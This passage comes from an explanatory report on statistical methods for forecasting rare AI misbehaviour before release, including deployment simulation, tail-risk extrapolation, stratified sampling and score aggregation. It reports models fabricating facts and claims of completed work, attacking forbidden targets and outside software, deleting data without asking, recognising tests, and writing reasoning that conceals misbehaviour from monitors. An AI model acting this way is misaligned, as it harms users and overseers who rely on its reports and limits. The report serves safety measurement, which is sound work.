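Three of those five concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the models. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which counts as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times. The evidence for the simulation's advantage is limited to large changes and comes from a few categories that recur across three releases.

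The old model's rate is hard to improve on as a forecast when the rate changes little, because its error equals the change. If a rate rises from 10 to 11 per 100,000, the old rate is off by a factor of 1.1. The simulation would need to be within 10% to do better, but with a sample of 200,000 replies, its forecast would have a standard error of more than 20% from chance alone. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 3 of the 9 categories whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and in 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by more.

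The second figure makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is, because it covers only the categories whose rates changed a lot. Those are the categories where the old rate was a poor forecast, and nobody can identify them before release. GPT-5.2 lied about tools 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. But it also forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127, and they rose to 322. A developer who saw both forecasts before release would have had no obvious way to tell which one to believe.

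One way to improve the forecast would be to multiply the old model's real rate by the proportional change in the simulated rate. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, so the combined forecast for GPT-5.4 is 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54. That is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the simulation's own forecast of 36.5. A fault that lowers both simulated rates by the same proportion doesn't affect the combined forecast. Over the nine content categories with published figures, the median error is about 1.25 for the combined forecast, 1.4 for the old rate and 1.5 for the simulation alone. Nine categories from one release are too few to prove that the combination is better, but it takes no extra work to calculate.

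### Where the large errors came from

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model differently or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To measure these two errors separately, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on the openings of its own real conversations, once these were available. Apart from chance, any gap between that simulated rate and the real one must come from the environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. The gap between that simulated rate and GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of using old conversations.

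Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 on the new model's conversations and 15 on the old model's. The simulated environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 3, and using the old model's conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. The two errors partly cancel, so the final forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of only 2.

Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment didn't exactly match the live one. With a perfect match, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected. If so, the errors should shrink, since a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. Using more recent conversations may also help, because rates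 of misbehaviour change even while the same model is in use.

The same check can give a developer some idea of the error before the next release. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI first simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the simulated rates with GPT-5.5's real ones. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content but not several of those for misaligned behaviour.

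### Whether models recognise the test

Old conversations should contain few signs of a test, since real users wrote them. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a full conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also had a monitor check the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The third measure, which they call metagaming, counts any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

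| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

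Scheming here means secretly working against the developer's or user's wishes, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The judge relied largely on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

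A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily reason about being tested when it isn't asked. The judge recognised nearly every AIME conversation as a test, but the model reasoned about grading or oversight in only 1.5% of them. The average for scheming also combines very different rates. One test about sabotaging a safety evaluation supplied well over half of the samples and had a rate of 44% on the second measure, while the other scheming tests ranged from 0% to 14%.

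For ordinary chat, simulated conversations contain about as few signs of a test as real ones do. This removes one source of error but doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. The simulation still underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

### Simulating the tools

Misbehaviour is harder to forecast for coding agents than for chat. An agent may call hundreds of tools during one task, and each result depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools and generate plausible results.

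Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

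The original conversation also lets the simulator reproduce failures such as a lost connection. These matter because agents often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly stops working.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested realism by comparing two endings to the same opening, one real and one simulated, and choosing which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated ending half the time. This one chose it 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four.

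This is good evidence that the aids help, but 49.5% means only that this judge couldn't tell the difference, and a stronger one might. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. An ending can also look realistic without giving the right rate of misbehaviour. For example, the simulator might produce perfect file listings but too few "permission denied" messages, which would give the agent fewer chances to get round a restriction.

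A more direct check is to simulate an existing model and compare its rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. When OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates were close, roughly within the margins of error.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has kept using the method, estimating rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.4 and then for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its July forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol included a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 30% in false claims of completed work. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It didn't correct for the number of categories, so in twenty such comparisons, about two would count as significant by chance alone.

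OpenAI could also have used the GPT-5.6 card to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use, but it says it couldn't do this fairly because it had changed the simulation so much in the meantime. A forecast that nobody checks loses the method's main advantage. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and running them once, alongside the improved ones, on the new model's real conversations.

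The forecast for coding agents got some confirmation. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol found an increase of similar size. However, some of the simulated tasks came from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI didn't base the forecast only on use of an older model.

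OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 73 severe actions by Sol and 34 by Astra, a fall of 53%. If the counts are independent, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 30% to 70%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Astra received more flags than Sol in one category, searching for credentials.

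Evaluation awareness was a bigger problem here than in the chat experiment. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. The originals came from a mixture of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulation. OpenAI repeated the count on tasks where neither model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This check would miss any awareness that a model didn't express in its reasoning.

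The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. One category, fabricated facts, counts replies that present something as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning, the measured rate will fall even if the model misleads users just as often. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra had more control over what its reasoning contained. Flags may therefore have dropped partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. This is a bigger concern for subtle deception than for highly destructive actions, which a monitor can usually recognise without seeing the model's reasoning.

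Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, faced the same difficulty. In its separate red-team tests, Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions aren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The rate of awareness was much lower in the simulated coding tasks, so they are better evidence about ordinary work than Apollo's tests, but weaker evidence than the chat results for GPT-5.2.

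### Public conversations as a substitute

OpenAI ran all of these studies on its own models, with its own graders and private data. It has an interest in showing that it can predict how its products behave, though it did publish the failed hypothesis and its own mistakes. No outside group seems to have published a replication, and repeating the main experiment would require recent private conversations that only OpenAI has.

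WildChat, a public dataset, is a partial workaround. Its creators gave people free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Williams and colleagues regenerated the final reply in 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

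Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. They ranked the models within each category by the WildChat rate and by the real rate, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57. This is better evidence than a correlation across all categories, because it can't come from some misbehaviours being more common than others. The forecasts of the rates themselves were rough, with 95% of the outcomes falling within a factor of 11 of the forecast.

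Forecasts based on WildChat are least accurate for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks. This is expected, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in the six categories most relevant to agents were about 37 times larger than in the others. The true size of the gap is unclear, because that number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misalignment categories, most of which belong to this group. Errors in these six categories were also significantly larger on a second measure.

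Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories only slightly, from an already large 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the final reply often doesn't show that the model was unsure.

Researchers can also use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 15 models from four developers 10,000 conversation openings from WildChat and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these eleven models had a correlation of 0.97.

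Such close agreement between ordinary chat and deliberate provocation is surprising. Perhaps models that behave well in everyday conversation also behave well in dangerous situations. Or perhaps Petri's total score mostly reflects common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, and is a poor measure of rare, serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared preference.

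### What ordinary conversations leave out

Old conversations don't include requests that people will make only once a new model can handle them. If the next version of the chat assistant can manage a user's bank account, last month's conversations won't show how it treats a suspicious payment. The GPT-5 models had such similar abilities that the study barely tested this problem, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work for a much more capable model.

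The chat simulation also stops after one reply. Suppose the new model flatters users slightly more than the old one, and users respond by confiding in it and asking for more reassurance. The harm would build up over twenty messages, but in the simulation the new model always continues a conversation that the old model shaped. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That suggests the effect is small on average across the 20 categories, though it could still matter for emotional reliance, which develops over time.

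The main study also excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from business customers, software built on OpenAI's models and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts may not hold for these cases. A company that plans to use the model in its customer-service system would do better to replay its own past conversations.

The most serious limitation is that dangerous situations may be scarce in ordinary traffic. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. In July 2026, some of its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while working on difficult cybersecurity problems. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest problems of the same kind and planted a second, forbidden target nearby. With the usual safeguards off and reasoning at its highest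 setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of attempts. On ordinary coding tasks, the monitor had flagged severe actions by the same model only 0.135% of the time.

Astra never attacked the forbidden target, which is consistent with its better result in the simulation. But it did misbehave when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI doesn't know how far these results apply to real systems.

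Past traffic could help a developer turn a result like 60 in 499 into a forecast of the rate of misbehaviour after release. It would show how often users give agents hard security problems with vague instructions and an open internet connection, if the sample contains enough of these tasks to count.

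## What can be said about failures too rare to appear in the test?

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but a popular product can stay under that limit and still fail a thousand times a day. Testers can learn more by measuring how close the model came to failing, or by testing risky requests more often than users send them. Both methods depend on assumptions about future use that the test can't confirm.

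### What zero failures means

If the true failure rate is *p* and a tester draws *n* independent responses at random from ordinary use, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

A test with no failures in 300,000 responses is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 100,000. A product that gives 100 million responses a day would then fail 1,000 times daily. To rule out an average of more than one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million responses without a failure. A 99% bound is looser, at 4.6/*n*, so the same 300,000 responses would allow about 1,500 failures a day.

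The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The bound can also be too low if the grader misses failures or the responses are related. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound should double to 6/*n*. If 300,000 responses come from 30,000 conversations, they may provide only as much information as 30,000 independent responses.

Developers can at least state the lowest failure rate their claim covers. Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would reach about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, or 3 in 100,000. Finding no failures in 100,000 responses would give the same bound. At 100 million responses a day, a kind of misbehaviour below that rate could still occur up to 3,000 times daily.

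### Measuring how close a query came to failure

Because a model's replies vary, the same query can get a harmless reply in the test and a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

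Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a small sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected in use. For each one, estimate its *elicitation probability* *p*, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
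3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate *S*(ψ), the share of all queries that would score higher than each. In a sample of 1,000, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
5. Extend the line to find the score that one query in *n* exceeds, −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. This is the forecast for the highest score among *n* queries, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

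The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of many draws approximately follows the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the share of values above a given level shrinks exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻², or 1%, and the tenth highest is 10⁻³. Going from the worst 1 query in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000 shrinks the negative exponent from 3 to 2, or by a third. If the trend is a straight line on the ψ scale, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is then 10^−1.33, or about 5%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 10^−0.89, or about 13%. A test that sampled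 one reply to each of the original 1,000 queries would probably find no failures.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even when each one is unlikely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

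In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the base models behind them. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute from the tested model's word probabilities without sampling replies.

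The straight-line forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders. The straight-line forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Larger samples reduced the average error, to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders with 1,000 test queries.

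A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful replies in general, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies to each query and checked whether they contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the method predicted that a later query would exceed 50% about 75% of the time.

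The team also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for a product, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of such an answer was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors were larger, at 14 points compared with 18 for the bell curve.

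### Where the straight line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined why such forecasts miss. Some error is unavoidable because a line fitted to ten scores is noisy. The forecasts also tend to be too high when the rarity of each score is estimated in the usual way. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose method underestimated the highest probability only 34% of the time.

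The accuracy of the forecast also depends on the shape of the tail. If the scores level off because they are close to a maximum, the straight line continues past them and the forecast is too high. If the scores rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low.

The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that the sample misses. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time. A sample of 1,000 queries would contain no such query about 90% of the time, whereas 100,000 queries would contain about ten. In the worked example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would still be 13% when the true figure was 50%. Fitting a better curve wouldn't help, because the scores of the other queries contain no information about the trick.

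Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic, scoring each prompt by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. The method would usually do better than this, since these figures use only 44 test prompts and the worst size for each model.

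A fixed margin can't reliably correct the error either, because the direction of the error can change with the number of test prompts. In a related analysis of the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts of a similar score for ten times as many prompts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000.

All of this assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study cases where the sources differ, and they warn that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can have almost identical scores overall and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores. So a developer who checks that the test resembles typical use still can't be sure that its most extreme scores resemble those in deployment.

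They propose training the model until its highest scores do fall on a line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they caution that training a model on a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

### Testing risky requests more often

Another approach is to test risky requests heavily and then allow for how seldom users send them. In **stratified sampling**, the tester divides use into groups, or strata, and samples each separately. If group *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of use and has a failure rate *p*ₕ, the overall rate is the weighted sum Σ*W*ₕ*p*ₕ. With *n*ₕ tests in each group, its standard error is

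√(Σ*W*ₕ²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ).

Suppose 1% of the requests to a chat assistant are risky. The tester samples 10,000 of these and 10,000 ordinary requests, and finds 100 failures among the risky ones and none among the others:

| Type of request | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1% | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 10 per 100,000 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

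The estimate is 10 failures per 100,000 requests, and the formula gives a standard error of 1. A simple random sample of 20,000 requests would contain about two failures, giving a standard error of about 7. Matching the stratified sample's standard error would take a million random requests.

However, that standard error is too small because it treats the ordinary failure rate as exactly zero. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no failures in 10,000 ordinary requests is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 30 per 100,000, three times the overall estimate. Lowering this limit requires a much larger sample of ordinary requests, which a deployment simulation can provide. If 300,000 replayed ordinary requests produced no failures, ordinary requests could add at most about 1 per 100,000 to the estimate.

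The weights matter just as much. If risky requests make up 3% of use instead of the assumed 1%, the true rate is 30 per 100,000 rather than 10, and more testing would not correct the estimate. To estimate the share, the tester could classify 10,000 random requests from past traffic. If 100 were risky, the estimated share would be 1%, with a relative error of about 10%, the same as from counting 100 failures. The risky requests in the test must also be a random sample of those that users send. If the tester writes harder ones, the 1% failure rate will be too high, and weighting by traffic will not correct it.

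Angell and colleagues apply the same principle to replies. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampling method. For example, if 200 of 500 replies are harmful, and each harmful reply is 4,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, the original's estimated rate is (200/500)/4,000, or 1 in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. It requires access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors couldn't use it on a commercial model.

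The result applies to one query at a time, and small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of such a reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But this was an easy test, because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups and the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first.

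*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that breaks one small probability into several larger ones that are multiplied together. It doesn't need access to the model's weights. To study extremely long replies, for instance, a tester could find the length that 10% of replies exceed, explore prompts that produce replies at least that long, and find the length that 10% of those replies exceed. If 30% of the replies remaining after three such steps pass the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. RareTrap produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, but its prompts are strings of word fragments chosen using random numbers. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of rates in deployment.

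### When false alarms outnumber failures

A grader's false alarms can outnumber rare failures, but a tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the reported failure rate. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is a failure, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. In a million replies, it flags 90 of the 100 real failures and about 1,000 harmless replies, so the reported rate is about eleven times the true one. If a new version of the model halved the true rate, the reported rate would fall by only 4%.

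If *s* is the share of failures that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the correction is

true rate = (reported rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Here that gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000. But the answer depends heavily on *f*. If the tester believed *f* was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be about 2 in 10,000. With 0.11%, it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. The tester would need about 100,000 replies known to be harmless to estimate *f* to within about 10%, and about 12 million to estimate the corrected rate to within 10%.

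Having people check every flagged reply usually takes less work. They would read 1,090 replies and keep the 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by *s*, which is 0.9 here, gives an estimated total of 100. This still requires a good estimate of *s*. The ten missed failures are scattered among almost 999,000 unflagged replies, so checking a random sample of those would probably find none. Testers can instead try the grader on known failures from stress tests, but these may be more obvious than the failures in ordinary use. If the grader never recognises some subtle form of deception, a correction based on obvious cases will not reveal it.

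With stratified sampling, false alarms make up a smaller share of flags. In the earlier example, where 1% of replies to risky requests are failures, about one flag in ten among those replies would be false, compared with eleven in twelve in the sample of all replies. But the tester should measure the grader's errors separately for each group, because a grader may be more likely to flag a harmless reply when the subject is dangerous.

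### Which claims need a stress test

A statistical forecast can support a claim about how often a known failure will occur, provided that future requests resemble the tested ones and the grader is accurate enough. It can also roughly estimate how much worse the worst case will get as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues tested this for increases of at most about a thousandfold. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million a day is a hundred-thousandfold increase.

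Ordinary sampling can't show that a catastrophic failure will almost never happen. A tester would need about 110 billion responses without such a failure to show that a product giving 100 million responses a day will average less than one a year. Past use also can't show what an attacker will achieve after trying hundreds of wordings, or what a model will do with a tool it has never had before. Testers need stress tests to investigate these questions.

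Jones and colleagues point out that a stress test, which deliberately searches for failures, can find some that are too rare to matter and miss others because it searched in the wrong place. After 500 attempts without a failure, the failure rate on similar attempts could still be as high as 0.6%, and other kinds of attack remain untested. But a developer can often act on a stress test without knowing how common the tested situation is. If a coding assistant deletes a customer database in 5 of 100 staged emergencies, its developer can take away its permission to delete databases.

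## How should scores from different tasks be combined into one number?

When two assistants are good at different things, the rule for combining their scores can determine which one ranks first. No rule suits every purpose, but to forecast how useful an assistant will be in one deployment, the best choice is usually an average that weights each kind of task by how often it comes up and how serious a failure would be. Severe misbehaviour needs a separate limit, because a small gain in usefulness can outweigh it in an average.

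### How the rule decides the winner

Suppose assistant A completes 90% of small code fixes but only 10% of large changes, while assistant B completes 45% of each.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 50 | 45 | A |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 45 | B |
| Mean weighted 20:80 by use | 26 | 45 | B |
| Lowest score | 10 | 45 | B |

The plain mean, or arithmetic mean, is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, so A, which scores 90 on small fixes and 10 on large changes, gets √(90 × 10) = 30. The weighted mean multiplies each score by that task's share of requests and adds the results. For a company where 20% of requests are small fixes and 80% are large changes, A gets 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26. A would have the higher weighted mean if small fixes made up more than about 44% of requests.

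The rules differ in how much a strong score on one task can make up for a weak score on another. In a plain mean, a point gained on one task offsets a point lost on another. In a geometric mean, doubling one score offsets halving another, so an extra point raises the mean more when it is added to a lower score. Ten extra points on large changes would raise A's geometric mean from 30 to 42, while the same gain on small fixes would raise it only to 32.

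*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to measure national wellbeing, describes a family of rules that includes both of these. Each rule in the family raises the scores to a power *p*, averages them, and takes the *p*th root. With *p* = 1 this is the plain mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. As *p* becomes very negative, the result approaches the lowest score, so high scores on other tasks no longer compensate for it.

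The right mean depends on how the tasks combine in use. If requests arrive separately and every success is worth the same, an average weighted by how often each task occurs equals the expected share of successes. Now suppose a project is useful only if one small fix and one large change both succeed. If the outcomes are independent, system A, which succeeds at 90% of small fixes and 10% of large changes, finishes 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of projects. System B, which succeeds at 45% of each, finishes 0.45² ≈ 20%. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as this product, so it suits work in which every step has to succeed.

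The geometric mean fails when any score is zero, because that makes the whole result zero. On GDPx, the benchmark of long professional tasks, every model scored zero in law. A geometric mean across fields would therefore give every model zero, however much they differed in the other ten fields.

### Minimum scores and safety limits

Averages are a poor way to judge safety. Suppose a chat assistant's overall score is the mean of its usefulness score and its safety score, the percentage of replies free of severe misbehaviour. If a new version misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 replies instead of 10, its safety score falls from 99.99 to 99.90. If its usefulness score also rises by a tenth of a point, its overall score goes up despite the tenfold increase in severe misbehaviour. The geometric mean would hardly help, since 99.90 is less than 0.1% below 99.99.

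A developer can avoid this by setting a maximum rate of severe misbehaviour and comparing usefulness only among versions that stay below it. The limit should apply to the upper end of the forecast's margin of error. With a limit of 25 per 100,000, a version with a forecast of 20, plus or minus 6, shouldn't pass yet, because its true rate could be 26. A larger sample might narrow the margin enough for it to pass.

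A minimum score can also make sense for ordinary skills when nobody can take over the tasks an agent does badly. An agent that handles refunds unattended in English and Spanish needs to be good enough in both. But if the company can send every Spanish request to staff, a minimum Spanish score would needlessly rule out an agent that is excellent in English but weak in Spanish.

Ranking systems by their lowest score also puts those tested in more categories at a disadvantage. Suppose an assistant's true score is 90% in each of ten categories, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the ten will be about 85% on average, through chance alone, and with more categories it would be lower still. A fixed minimum for each category has a similar problem, because with more categories there are more chances to fail one by bad luck.

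Combining scores also requires weighing different kinds of misbehaviour against each other. In an earlier example, one release produced 100 mild and 2 severe misbehaviours per 100,000 responses, and the next produced 60 mild and 10 severe. If a severe case counts *w* times as much as a mild one, the totals are 100 + 2*w* and 60 + 10*w*, so the new release is worse whenever *w* is more than 5. Someone who thinks a severe case is 20 times as bad as a mild one and someone who thinks it is 200 times as bad would therefore agree that the new release is worse.

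### Scores in different units

A tester can't sensibly average percentages, minutes and dollars as they stand. One common solution is to divide each result by that of a reference system, but the choice of reference can then decide the winner:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean ratio with X as reference | Mean ratio with Y as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 40 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Y | 20 | 20 | 1.25 | 1 |

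Averaging score ratios with the arithmetic mean makes whichever system is not the reference look better. Suppose X scores 10 and 40 on two tasks, and Y scores 20 on both. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 20/10 = 2 and 20/40 = 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y seems 25% better. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so X seems 25% better.

Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned computer engineers about this in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) and recommended the geometric mean. In the example, the geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 whichever system is the reference, so the systems tie. Changing the reference divides every system's geometric mean by the same number, so it can't change the ranking.

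A ranking that doesn't depend on the reference may still be wrong. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, called the geometric mean "consistently wrong" and used Fleming and Wallace's own numbers to show why. Processor X takes 20 units of time on one program and 40 on another, while processor Y takes 10 and 80. If the programs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, X takes 28 units on average and Y takes 38. The weighted geometric means are 26.4 for X and 23.0 for Y, which makes Y look faster even though it takes longer to do the work.

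Smith recommended choosing the quantity that matters, which for him was time, totalling it over the expected workload, and only then dividing by a reference, which avoids averaging ratios. Fleming and Wallace also accepted that raw times can be added, but they disagreed with Smith about what to do with ratios.

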